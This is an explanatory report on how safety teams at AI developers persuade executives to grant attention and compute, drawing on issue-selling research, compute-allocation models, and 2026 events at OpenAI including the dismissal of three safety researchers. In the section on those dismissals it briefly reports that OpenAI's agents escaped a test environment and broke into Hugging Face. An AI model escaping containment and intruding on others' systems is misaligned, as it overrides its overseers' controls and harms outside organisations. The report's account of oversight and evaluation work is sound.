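# How safety teams inside AI developers win leadership attention and compute

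## What issue selling is and how AI developers allocate compute

Issue selling is management researchers' term for attempts by people below the top of an organisation to draw executives' attention to an issue and shape how they understand it. The person or team making the attempt is the seller. Researchers developed the idea by studying manufacturers, health services and other organisations, and it also applies, with some adjustment, to safety teams inside AI developers. A safety team is any group at a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google whose main job is to find or reduce harm from the company's own models. Some do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and remain responsive to human oversight. Others test new models for dangerous abilities or monitor what models do once customers have them.

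A safety team depends on compute and on senior executives' time, both of which other people control. Compute is the processing capacity for training, testing and running AI models, and companies usually count it in chip-hours. Product teams also want compute and executives' time, as do capability teams, which work on making models more able. A safety team that wins the executives' time but gets no compute can't run its experiments.

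### Executives' attention as a scarce resource

Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford set out the theory of issue selling in *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993). They start from the premise that executives cannot attend to every development that might matter, so some issues are passed over while others of equal importance get attention. Middle managers affect the outcome because they often know about a problem before their superiors do. They can supply or withhold information about it, frame it as a particular kind of issue by choosing which aspects to stress, and mobilise resources behind it, such as colleagues' time or a slot in a planning meeting. An engineer who withholds a worrying test result because it does not seem worth a director's time is therefore also shaping the agenda.

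Dutton and Ashford combined three older theories. Research on upward influence covers the tactics subordinates use to get their way with superiors, such as reasoned argument, coalitions and bargaining. According to work on claiming behaviour, from the sociology of social problems, a condition becomes a recognised problem when people make claims about it and others accept them, so severity alone does not put it on an agenda. Impression management theory describes how people control the way others see them, and explains why a manager who believes in an issue may still keep quiet about it.

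*The Construction of A Strategic Issue* (Vacquier, Garreau and Dameron, 2024) describes an issue as new information or a new event that the seller believes could help or harm the organisation's competitiveness, or even threaten its survival. A safety concern fits that description only in part. If a model helps someone build a weapon, the harm falls first on people outside the company, and it may or may not affect the company's competitiveness.

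### What managers said had worked

In *Moves that Matter* (2001), Dutton and Ashford, with Regina O'Neill and Katherine Lawrence, examined 82 accounts of issue selling by managers in one organisation. They sorted what the managers described doing into "moves" and compared successful attempts with failed ones. They wanted to recover the managers' implicit theories of what persuades people at the top.

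Packaging moves cover how a seller presents an issue and what the seller ties it to. *Lower-status experts' influence on health-care managers' decision-making* (Liff and Wikström, 2021), which draws on the 2001 study for its own research in Sweden, describes packaging as fitting the message to the company's business plan and putting the facts in the right order and form. Successful sellers presented their proposal as a rational, incremental step towards goals the organisation already had. A safety team that followed their example would ask for enough compute to run one defined test on the next model, and would propose its five-year research programme later.

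Involvement moves are choices about whom to bring in. According to Liff and Wikström's summary of the findings, successful sellers involved a wide range of colleagues early, particularly people at or above their own level, and kept their bosses informed. Process moves are choices about how formal to make the attempt, how much to prepare, and when to act. The managers persisted, but they waited for good moments to act. Persistence and waiting are compatible, since a seller who has kept working on an issue has the material ready when a good moment comes.

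The same move can succeed for one manager and fail for another, which the four researchers attributed partly to differences in three kinds of knowledge about the organisation. Relational knowledge is knowing who decides, whom they listen to and who will lose if the proposal goes through. Normative knowledge is knowing what counts as proper conduct there, such as whether people expect a memo or a demonstration and how much data they want to see. Strategic knowledge is understanding the organisation's goals and plans well enough to see how the issue relates to them. A researcher fresh from a university may understand alignment very well but lack all three.

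The evidence is weak partly because all the accounts came from a single organisation, which may not work like an AI developer. The managers also gave their accounts after they knew the outcomes. Those whose proposals succeeded have reason to remember preparing carefully, while those whose proposals failed may blame the timing when the executives simply disagreed. The comparison therefore shows which moves managers associate with success, but not whether those moves caused it.

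Howard-Grenville (2007), in *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time*, used observation, archives and interviews spanning six years to study a group of employees at a high-tech manufacturer who tried to bring environmental considerations into the design of new manufacturing processes. The moves they used to sell the issue changed significantly over the period. Howard-Grenville's explanation is that the group gradually accumulated assets and that its members adjusted their moves in light of earlier attempts. For a safety team, this is probably more useful than a study of a single attempt, because the team repeatedly asks the same executives for compute and each request affects its standing in the next.

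Vacquier and colleagues interviewed 42 middle managers in sectors from canned seafood to construction, and found issue selling less solitary and less rational than earlier work had implied. Sellers first traded fragments of a story informally with colleagues they were close to, and the issue's importance to the company emerged from these exchanges. They later assembled the fragments into a case for a formal meeting. One manager at a car-parts maker persuaded superiors to take up a major malfunction in the braking system of a flagship product, which is about the closest this literature comes to a safety team's situation. These interviews were also retrospective, and gave only the sellers' side. In *The Relational Dynamics of Issue Selling*, Lauche and Erez (2023) avoided relying on hindsight by following middle managers in six manufacturing companies over time. They found that discontent,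 which earlier studies had linked to fear and inhibition, can also energise sellers.

### What a developer spends compute on

Unlike attention, a company's compute use can be counted, at least in principle. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers publish how they divide their compute, and they list categories with an example. The percentages below come from that example and are purely illustrative, not measured at any company.

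| Use of compute | What it covers | Share in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Running models for people who reach them through an app, a website or a programming interface | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds training | The part of customer use whose output the company trains on, directly or after rewording | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Automated filters that check for misuse | 4% |
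| Capabilities R&D | Experiments on algorithms and data, training stronger models, and other work that makes models more able | 64% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | Research with minimal effect on capabilities, the natural home of much safety research | 4% |
| Idle | Spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use | 7% |

Safety work appears in more than one row. Alignment experiments belong mostly to research, while misuse filters run on customer traffic. Safety work also includes monitoring overhead, the extra compute needed to check what a model does during training, testing or use. Unlike a research project, which ends, a filter adds this overhead for as long as the product runs. If customer traffic doubles, the compute the filter needs roughly doubles too, unless engineers find a more efficient method.

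The boundary between the two research rows is hard to draw, and Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition. They count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Under this rule, a study that made a model follow instructions more reliably would probably count toward the 64%, even if the people who ran it thought of it as alignment research. A safety team and a finance department could therefore honestly report different totals for the same quarter.

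Extra compute for safety has to come from other uses or from idle machines. If a company with the example split doubled the compute for its non-capabilities research, the additional four percentage points would be a sixteenth of the capabilities share if taken from there, or about a fifth of the share that serves customers. The idle 7% could supply less than its size suggests, because the company keeps some of those machines as spares and has not yet got others running.

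*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of this choice. A lab divides a growing stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimise the accumulated risk of catastrophe, subject to limits on how much service customers lose and how long any new capability is delayed. Taking compute from customers for safety research does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each advance, but customers wait longer for better models. The better source depends on how much customers stand to gain when the lab finishes its frontier work. If that gain is above a threshold, delay is so harmful that the extra compute should come from customers' current service. If it is below the threshold, some should come from capability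 research as well.

In Gan's baseline case, early safety research that uses compute taken from customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% where the initial risk is smaller. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. The more modest lesson for an issue seller inside a company is that a request for safety compute is also a proposal to leave less for others. The heads of product and capability research will each want to know whether the compute would come from their team.

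Real figures are scarce and already old. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, used press reports to estimate that OpenAI's 2024 spending included $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running models for use) and $1 billion for research compute, with the last amount spread over several years. None of these figures separates safety work from other work.

### Quarterly budgets and flex requests

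*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) describes how OpenAI allocated compute at the time, based on interviews with half a dozen anonymous people who knew the work of its Superalignment team. OpenAI had announced the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling future AI systems more intelligent than people. The team received a share of the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers whose projects came up between budget meetings could request "flex" compute, meaning chip time beyond the budget. Senior executives decided whether to grant these requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the Superalignment team the decisions, which the sources said were routinely refusals. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in making the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

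An arrangement like this gives a seller two occasions to ask for compute. At the quarterly review, executives consider a team's claim alongside everyone else's, and the team must defend any compute it wins again three months later. A flex request is smaller and quicker, but it comes after executives have settled the other budgets, so whoever grants it must find unclaimed chips or take them from another team. Flex requests are easy to refuse because refusing one changes no policy and leaves the team's budget intact. The difficulty of getting extra compute mid-quarter hurts research plans more than product plans, because a surprising result in the third week can call for far more compute than anyone had thought to request.

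More recent accounts describe the pressure on compute allocation but not the procedure. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Tae Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company had been short of compute for many years and that every team had people whose productivity depended directly on how much they got. "The most intense internal conversations we have are about that allocation," he said. In a company video covered by Gizmodo in *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, Brockman said that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to launch features and invest in research. He thus described the same competition between customers and research that appears in Gan's model, though he was speaking of research in general, not safety research.

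Competition for compute at Google affected one of the best-known researchers in the field. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a longtime employee who had left to start a company. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards.

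At SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, internal teams also compete for compute with rival developers who rent it. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that these rentals now bring in more than half the company's money. Elon Musk has meanwhile sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine and warned engineers that they can be fired for wasting chips. When a company can rent out its chips, using them internally means giving up rental income, and a safety experiment has to look worth that loss. The Google and SpaceX reports do not concern safety teams, but they suggest that a safety team refused compute in 2026 cannot assume that executives singled it out.

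### How far the middle-manager model fits a safety team

Most members of a safety team are in roughly the same position as Dutton and Ashford's middle managers. They see problems early but do not set budgets, so they have to persuade the busy people who do. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews half a decade of research on people who do responsible AI work in companies. In many of the studies, practitioners describe their strategies for convincing leadership to invest in this work, which suggests that leaders do not usually invest in it unasked.

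Liff and Wikström studied a group whose position is even closer to a safety team's, a 90-person occupational health unit that advised managers across a Swedish regional organisation with 50,000 employees. Its nurses, ergonomists and engineers had no authority over the hospital managers they advised, who were traditionally physicians with a high regard for their own expertise. The unit had a reputation for influencing decisions about rehabilitation, but not about preventing work-related illness or promoting well-being. Liff and Wikström suggest that the law may explain the difference, because it gave managers responsibilities for rehabilitation and procedures to follow. Safety researchers also advise people who often know the models as well as they do. If the parallel holds, a test that a law or company policy already requires should need much less selling than one based on the safety team's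 judgement.

The model fits worst at the top of the research staff. Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike, had co-founded OpenAI, served as its chief scientist and sat on its board, where he voted in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. By contrast, the managers whom Vacquier and colleagues interviewed ranked one to four levels below general management. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and Kahn's sources said the team had thereby lost the only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. If they are right, the team's case had depended on one person's standing, which better packaging or preparation could not replace. One source said instead that the compute problems went back to the team's beginning, which would mean that even a co-founder's standing had not been enough.

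Leading researchers have influence with their employers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes elite researchers leading a revolt at their own companies. Researchers whom a competitor would hire immediately have more bargaining power than most middle managers. But Shazeer's experience suggests this power is limited, since Google had paid billions for his return and still moved the compute elsewhere.

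A developer's stated mission also changes what a safety team has to sell. Much of the 1993 theory concerns getting executives to recognise an issue. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it had already said publicly that superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence and that it had no solution for controlling such a system, and it promised a fifth of its existing compute to the problem. The team did not have to establish that the issue mattered. Vacquier and colleagues counted an attempt as a success when the decision-maker recognised the issue as strategic, so by their measure the team had succeeded on the day OpenAI announced it. It still had to get executives to put their professed belief ahead of products they also believed in, and to do so again each quarter. A stated mission helps because sellers can hold executives to their own words, but it can also get in the way,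 since executives who see the whole company as serving safety may see a capability project as serving safety too.

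## Judging whether leaders will listen and finding allies

Before asking for compute, a safety lead has to judge whether the executives who allocate it will listen, and what they themselves risk by asking. Management researchers have studied this judgement mostly by asking managers what they look for. There is also evidence from inside an AI developer. In the autumn of 2026, researchers at OpenAI said they had helped to change the company's political positions, and in the same period OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff.

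### Signs of a favourable context

Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (1997), in *Reading the wind*, ran two studies of what middle managers consider when deciding whether to raise a strategic issue with top management. They first asked managers to describe what made the context favourable or unfavourable. Managers most often named top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture as favourable, and they named fear of negative consequences, downsizing and uncertainty as unfavourable.

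The favourable signs are about how people in the organisation behave, whereas downsizing and uncertainty are company circumstances. An executive who usually listens may therefore be unreceptive in a bad quarter. Uncertainty is close to permanent at an AI developer, so anyone who waited for it to pass before raising an issue would never raise it. A compute shortage is probably the nearest equivalent to downsizing, since both make managers concentrate on defending what they have.

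Like the managers' accounts in the 2001 study, these answers record beliefs about what sways executives, and the beliefs may be wrong.

Dutton, Ashford and colleagues returned to the question in *Red Light, Green Light* (2002), using a more sensitive issue, the equal treatment of women at work. They examined the cues women used to judge whether it was safe and worthwhile to raise the issue, including the qualities of top management, the culture, and the mix of men and women around them. A safety researcher can look for similar cues without asking anyone, such as which executives have done safety work themselves, whether safety staff attend the meetings that decide on a launch, and whether people who raised awkward findings last year have since gained or lost responsibility. This evidence is indirect, and a newcomer is likely to misread it.

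### Image risk

Image risk is the damage a seller expects to their own standing from raising an issue. The managers in the second of the 1997 studies saw three major contributors to it: breaking the organisation's norms for raising issues, selling in a way that leaves the seller politically vulnerable, and having a distant relationship with top management. These concern the seller's conduct and position rather than the content of the issue, so if the managers were right, a safety lead can reduce image risk considerably without softening the concern.

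In *Out on a Limb* (1998), Susan Ashford and colleagues surveyed women managers about their willingness to raise gender-equity issues. The women were more willing when they felt that the organisation supported them and when they had close, trusting relationships with decision-makers. Women who reported these conditions also tended to expect a better chance of success and less damage to their image. The survey measured stated willingness, not whether the women spoke up or got executives to act.

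Gender equity is a closer parallel to AI safety than most of the issues in this literature, because colleagues may hear a concern about either one as an accusation. But the parallel is imperfect, because hardly anyone at a company that professes a safety mission will think it improper to mention safety. Researchers instead risk being seen as wanting to delay every launch or as careless with confidential results. Executives may also discount a warning that comes with a request for chips, since the team giving the warning would receive them.

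### Questions to ask before speaking

A safety lead could adapt these findings into questions to answer before the meeting, though nobody has tested such questions at an AI developer.

- When did this executive last change a decision because of something a subordinate showed them? A recent example is better evidence of willingness to listen than a general invitation to raise concerns. For compute, the record of earlier requests is more telling still. If the executive has refused the last five, a sixth in the same form will probably fail too.
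- How do people here normally raise something like this? A demonstration may be normal in one company and look like an ambush in another.
- Who would give up compute, and have they heard about the proposal? A team lead who learns of it in front of the chief executive has every reason to oppose it.
- Has the seller spoken with the decision-maker about anything else in recent months? If every contact is a warning or a request, the relationship is distant even if the two people sit on the same floor.
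- What would happen to the seller if the concern turned out to be mistaken? People who can't answer this are likely to assume the worst, and a manager can sometimes settle it in one conversation.

Researchers sometimes have to raise an issue even when the answers are unfavourable. The managers in these studies were choosing whether to promote strategic issues, most of which could wait. A researcher who finds that a deployed model is helping people break into computer systems has to report it whatever the context. They can use the answers only to decide whom to tell first and whom to bring with them.

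### Alone or with allies, in private or on the record

A researcher who takes a concern to leadership alone can act quickly, control the message and limit how many people know about a sensitive result. But an executive can dismiss the concern as one person's preoccupation, and only the researcher risks their reputation. The 2001 study of managers' moves associated success with involving colleagues early. Allies share the risk and make the concern harder to dismiss, but they have their own priorities. For example, a product head may support a new misuse filter only if it adds no delay for customers, and the resulting filter may catch less misuse.

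The most useful ally for a compute request is often the person who would lose compute if it were granted. If the head of a capability team tells the executives that the alignment team can have a block of chips between two training runs, the executives have no conflict to settle. Another safety researcher's support helps less because the executives already expect it.

A sponsor is a senior person who argues for an issue in meetings that the team raising it doesn't attend. A team that learns the outcome of its compute requests from a vice president needs someone to speak for it before the decision. Relying on one sponsor is risky, as the Superalignment team found when Sutskever lost his influence. A sponsor may also support a project's aim without having approved every step the team takes to pursue it.

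A private conversation lets an executive ask basic questions and change their mind without others watching, but it leaves no record, so a promise of chips is easy to forget. A formal request creates a record and usually obliges someone to answer. However, it also gives opponents a chance to organise, and a formal refusal can be harder to reverse than a private one. So it seems sensible to begin privately and put the request in writing once its terms are clear. The managers in Vacquier and colleagues' study did much the same when they traded fragments of a story before a formal meeting.

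Going to the board is also formal, but it bypasses the executives. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, wrote a memo about how OpenAI protected its models and methods against espionage, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quotes his account that the human-resources department gave him an official warning for sharing it. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. According to the same post, the main official reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, but OpenAI also told him that it was firing him rather than just warning him because of the security memo. OpenAI later said that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

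An employee's legal protection also depends on whom they tell. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says California law protects employees from being fired for blowing the whistle to the government, to law enforcement or inside their own company. He knows of no law that protects disclosure to a private outside organisation, and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. A safety researcher whose best allies work at an outside evaluation group therefore has less protection when disclosing concerns to them than when complaining to a director.

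### Standing over repeated attempts

*Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time: Issue Selling as Resourcing* uses the idea of resourcing to explain how the environmental group it studied could use its accumulated assets. An asset, such as expertise or a good relationship with an engineering manager, becomes a resource when members use it in a way that the organisation recognises as legitimate. For example, process engineers might ignore a specialist's knowledge of emissions rules until the specialist uses it to solve a problem in the engineers' own design, on the engineers' schedule.

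This suggests that small requests are worth making because they can help a safety team with later ones. Suppose a team obtains chips for a two-week test, finishes on time and finds a fault that the product group then fixes. When the team makes its next request, it has a result to point to, a colleague who will vouch for it, and a better idea of what the executives want to know.

Standing can fall by the same process, although Howard-Grenville's study is mainly about a group that accumulated it. A team that twice predicts a serious failure that doesn't occur will find it harder to convince leaders the third time, even if all three predictions were reasonable given what it knew. Leaving chips idle also damages a team's standing, because the head of a rival team will remember it at the next budget review. Some assets, such as trust, can belong to individuals. If the only researcher whom the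 head of infrastructure trusts leaves, the team immediately loses that trust, so it makes sense for more than one member to deal with each important executive.

### What elite researchers are said to have changed

Some researchers can skip much of this patient work because their employers are afraid of losing them. Curi reports that competition for the best researchers has pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that companies let them post comments and criticism on X with few restrictions. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep top researchers.

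Curi connects several changes at OpenAI with this kind of pressure. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempt to make a deal with the Pentagon.

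OpenAI gave Curi a different explanation. A spokesperson said the company has a lot of internal debate and welcomes it, but that its policy positions are ultimately driven by what it sees in its own technology and how fast capabilities are advancing. People close to the companies said executives were also adapting to a political backlash and, since they expected some regulation anyway, preferred to shape it. All of these pressures grew in the same months, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so we can't tell from the timing which of them led to the changes. The researchers may well have had an influence, but most of the evidence for it comes from the researchers themselves.

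None of the reported changes concerned compute. A company can endorse a bill without taking chips from any of its teams, but more compute for safety would often come out of capability research. The researchers with the most leverage are those whom companies need to build better models, and they can sign a petition for caution and still want the chips for their own experiments. A safety team that counts them as allies should find out whether they would also support giving it more compute.

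### The dismissals of October 2026

The dispute over the dismissals began with a security incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records. According to Nolan, they had six days. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September, citing a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed access to data from only one week of the agents' operation. Three days later Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

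On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI says the three mishandled information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that an investigation found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company adds that it found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed, and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. It also praised their willingness to challenge ideas. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports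 that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The three gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X. Each described a different event:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, he replied. The letter adds that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while the investigation was going on.
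- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had been seeking commitments from several companies to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can still check what a model is doing, for instance by reading its written reasoning. He says he did this in discussion with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.
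- Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

The three also denied leaking material for an article about OpenAI's model designs. They wrote that dismissals "executed and communicated so abruptly" were making the company's culture less open because staff could no longer tell what conduct was acceptable.

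Both sides agree that OpenAI's stated reasons for the firings concern the handling of information. They disagree about whether the three broke the rules in force at the time, and whether OpenAI used those rules as a pretext. Their accounts of METR's role conflict less than they first appear to. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the mishandling went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, so contacts with METR could have been one of several violations. Korbak, however, says OpenAI gave him no reason other than the METR contacts.

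OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to check its findings. The former employees have an interest in their own version and know only what the company told them. Aschenbrenner's case in 2024 was similar. He was officially accused of sharing information outside the company, but he believed the real cause was his warnings. Such cases could arise at a company that punishes dissent, or at one that is unusually strict about leaks and employs safety researchers who work closely with outsiders.

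The claim about a chill concerns people who still work at OpenAI, and no one has published a staff survey or a count of concerns raised before and after October. The claim could be true even if OpenAI acted in good faith, because a researcher who can't tell which messages to METR were improper may decide to send none. Managers in the 1997 study also named fear of negative consequences and uncertainty as signs of an unfavourable context.

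Three dismissals don't show how often employees lose their jobs for speaking up, because concerns raised without consequence rarely reach the press. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition for the industry to pace AI development, and neither side has named a signature as a reason for dismissal. Open, collective criticism may have been safer at OpenAI than quiet work with outside organisations, though the case is too small to establish that.

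On either account, senior support for a project is not permission for each exchange it requires. Balesni believed that board members and executives supported the work, but OpenAI still dismissed him. A safety lead who needs to share material outside the company should get written approval that names the recipient and the material. That would not stop an employer looking for a pretext, but it would make an honest dispute about the rules much less likely.

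### Working with outside evaluators after the dismissals

The three had feared that OpenAI would use their departure to end its work with METR or to narrow what outside auditors could see. A research leader at OpenAI wrote in an internal memo, quoted by NPR, that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI has continued its work with METR. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November, lists METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as outside assessors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date (training in which a model learns from rewards) and will set its own priorities within the agreed access.

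The concern about access has held up better. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff.

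The terms on conversations with employees matter most to a safety researcher looking for allies. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive discussion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition under which Apollo may not publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. For Apollo, these terms meet the letter's request that OpenAI set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Approved staff now have a sanctioned way to reach an outside ally, but anyone else who contacts Apollo should assume that OpenAI will know.

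## Framing a safety concern for top management

A safety lead who has found a receptive executive still has to decide how to frame the concern. The lead can present the same test result as a danger to the public, a defect in a product or an obstacle to the next model. The managers in the 2001 study made this choice as one of their packaging moves. Other researchers have tested parts of this choice in surveys and experiments, though not at AI developers.

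### Threats and opportunities

In 1987 Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson proposed that executives sort strategic issues into threats and opportunities, and that the label influences what the organisation does next. Scholars have used this scheme more than any other to categorise issues, according to the systematic review *Strategic Issues*. In the original definitions, quoted in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2006), a threat is a negative situation in which loss is likely and the decision-maker has little control, while an opportunity is a positive one in which gain is likely and the decision-maker has a fair amount of control.

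Jackson and Dutton's *Discerning threats and opportunities* (1988) reports two studies of how managers recognise threats and opportunities. The first identified the features managers associate with each label, and the second, an experiment, showed that an issue's features lead managers to see it as one or the other. Managers were more sensitive to signs of threat than to signs of opportunity. A falling score on a safety test suggests a likely loss that executives may not be able to control, so they will probably see a threat even if the safety team calls it an opportunity. The team can address the doubt about control more easily than the likely loss, for instance by bringing a plan that would show within weeks what is going wrong.

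The threat-rigidity hypothesis, which Staw, Sandelands and Dutton put forward in 1981, holds that people under threat take in less information, tighten control and repeat what they already know how to do. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory predicts nearly the opposite, that people who expect a loss take more risks to escape it. George and colleagues reconcile the two theories by distinguishing loss of resources from loss of control. They propose that executives who expect to lose something tangible, such as money, look for new solutions, while executives who feel they are losing control of events return to familiar ones. In earlier studies, managers' perceptions of the two kinds of loss correlated only moderately (.50 to .56), so an executive can feel one without the other. George and colleagues do not test their theory, but it suggests a reason not to tell executives only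 that nobody knows what the model might do, since that could make them feel they are losing control.

Zürn, Buder and Unfried (2024), in *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty*, tested threat rigidity in two online experiments, each with 150 people in the United States. Participants read six business scenarios, three written as threats and three as opportunities, and decided in each whether the company should innovate. In both experiments they usually chose to innovate, but less often when the scenario was written as a threat. In one, they did so in 65% of the threats and 72% of the opportunities, a small effect (a standardised difference of 0.18). In the other, where participants first rated how much they would regret a failed innovation, the figures were 58% and 77% (0.46). The participants were members of the public and had nothing at stake.

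*Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* (Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber, 2001) studied real companies and found the effects that earlier theory predicted for threats, but not those it predicted for opportunities. Clark Gilbert's research on how established companies respond to disruptive change, as summarised in ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, concluded that seeing the change as a threat gets a company to spend money on it but also makes the company cling to its existing processes. *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change* (König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl, 2021) re-examined this with data from book retailers and telecommunications companies. It found that the prospect of loss loosened budgets only when decision-makers felt moderately in control. The prospect of gain could also loosen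 them, at least when decision-makers thought the change particularly relevant and felt strongly in control.

If the same holds at an AI developer, a frightening result might persuade executives to provide more chips, but for more of the existing tests rather than the new kind of study the safety team wanted. However, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than four decades of work on threat rigidity and concluded that researchers still need to clarify which threats cause it and in what conditions. It therefore seems safest for the safety team to state the loss plainly and give the executive something specific to do about it.

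### Business and moral arguments

Employees can frame an issue in business terms, by its effect on revenue, costs, legal exposure, reputation or competitive position. They can also frame it in moral terms, by what is right or by the harm done to people, regardless of the effect on the company. They tend to assume that executives respond to the business frame.

*Crafting social issues at work* (Sonenshein, 2006) reports an experiment with MBA students, which Conner (2007) describes in *From the Bottom Line of Our Hearts*. Each student chose a social issue that mattered to them and gave their private reasons for caring about it. Half then read about a company that embraced social responsibility, and half about one that avoided it. Each student then wrote a memo to persuade a boss, a peer or a subordinate at that company to care about the issue. The memos gave more economic reasons, and fewer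 reasons based on values such as fairness, than the private statements did. The shift was greater when students wrote to a boss or to someone at the company that avoided social responsibility.

The experiment measured what students wrote, not whether their memos persuaded anyone. It therefore doesn't establish Sonenshein's conclusion that people who adapt their arguments in this way can bring about change even in unwelcoming companies.

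*Individual Environmental Initiative* (Andersson and Bateman, 2000) compared successful and failed attempts to champion environmental issues in American companies, using surveys and interviews with 132 champions. The successful champions put more effort into watching for environmental developments, framed and presented the issue in particular ways, and used several influence tactics. Some of these methods worked only in companies with a strong "environmental paradigm", meaning roughly that concern for the environment was already part of how people in the company thought. The champions had volunteered for the study, so it may have missed people who tried once and gave up.

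The most direct evidence on which argument works comes from *The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019), which reports three field surveys and an experiment. Michigan Ross' *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money* describes two of the surveys. In one, almost half of 141 working adults said they had raised a social issue with management. They reported most success when they had used moral language and tied the issue to the organisation's mission and values. Because people may misjudge their own success, the other survey paired 88 employees with their managers. The employees reported which arguments they had used, and the managers rated how persuasive they had been and whether the organisation had acted. Moral language tied to the mission was again associated with more attention, time and money for the issue. Economic language was less effective, as was moral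 language not tied to the mission.

In the experiment, 170 adults imagined that they were supervisors at a manufacturing company and read an employee's business and moral arguments for a green technology. This time the business argument did better. Mayer suggested that participants may have answered according to how they believed managers should decide. That is possible, but the researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the result. The surveys covered real requests to real managers, but they can't rule out that employees used moral language mainly with managers who already sympathised.

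*Does the Moral Case Work at Work?* (Mayer, 2016), an earlier presentation of this research, reported that the business case had no effect across five studies and that the moral case sometimes helped. One chart compares attempts with more or less moral language and with good or poor fit. Its effectiveness axis runs from 5 to 6, so the best combination beat the worst by at most one point. A well-chosen frame can help a reasonable request, but it probably won't persuade an executive who has strong reasons to refuse.

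### What makes a moral argument fit

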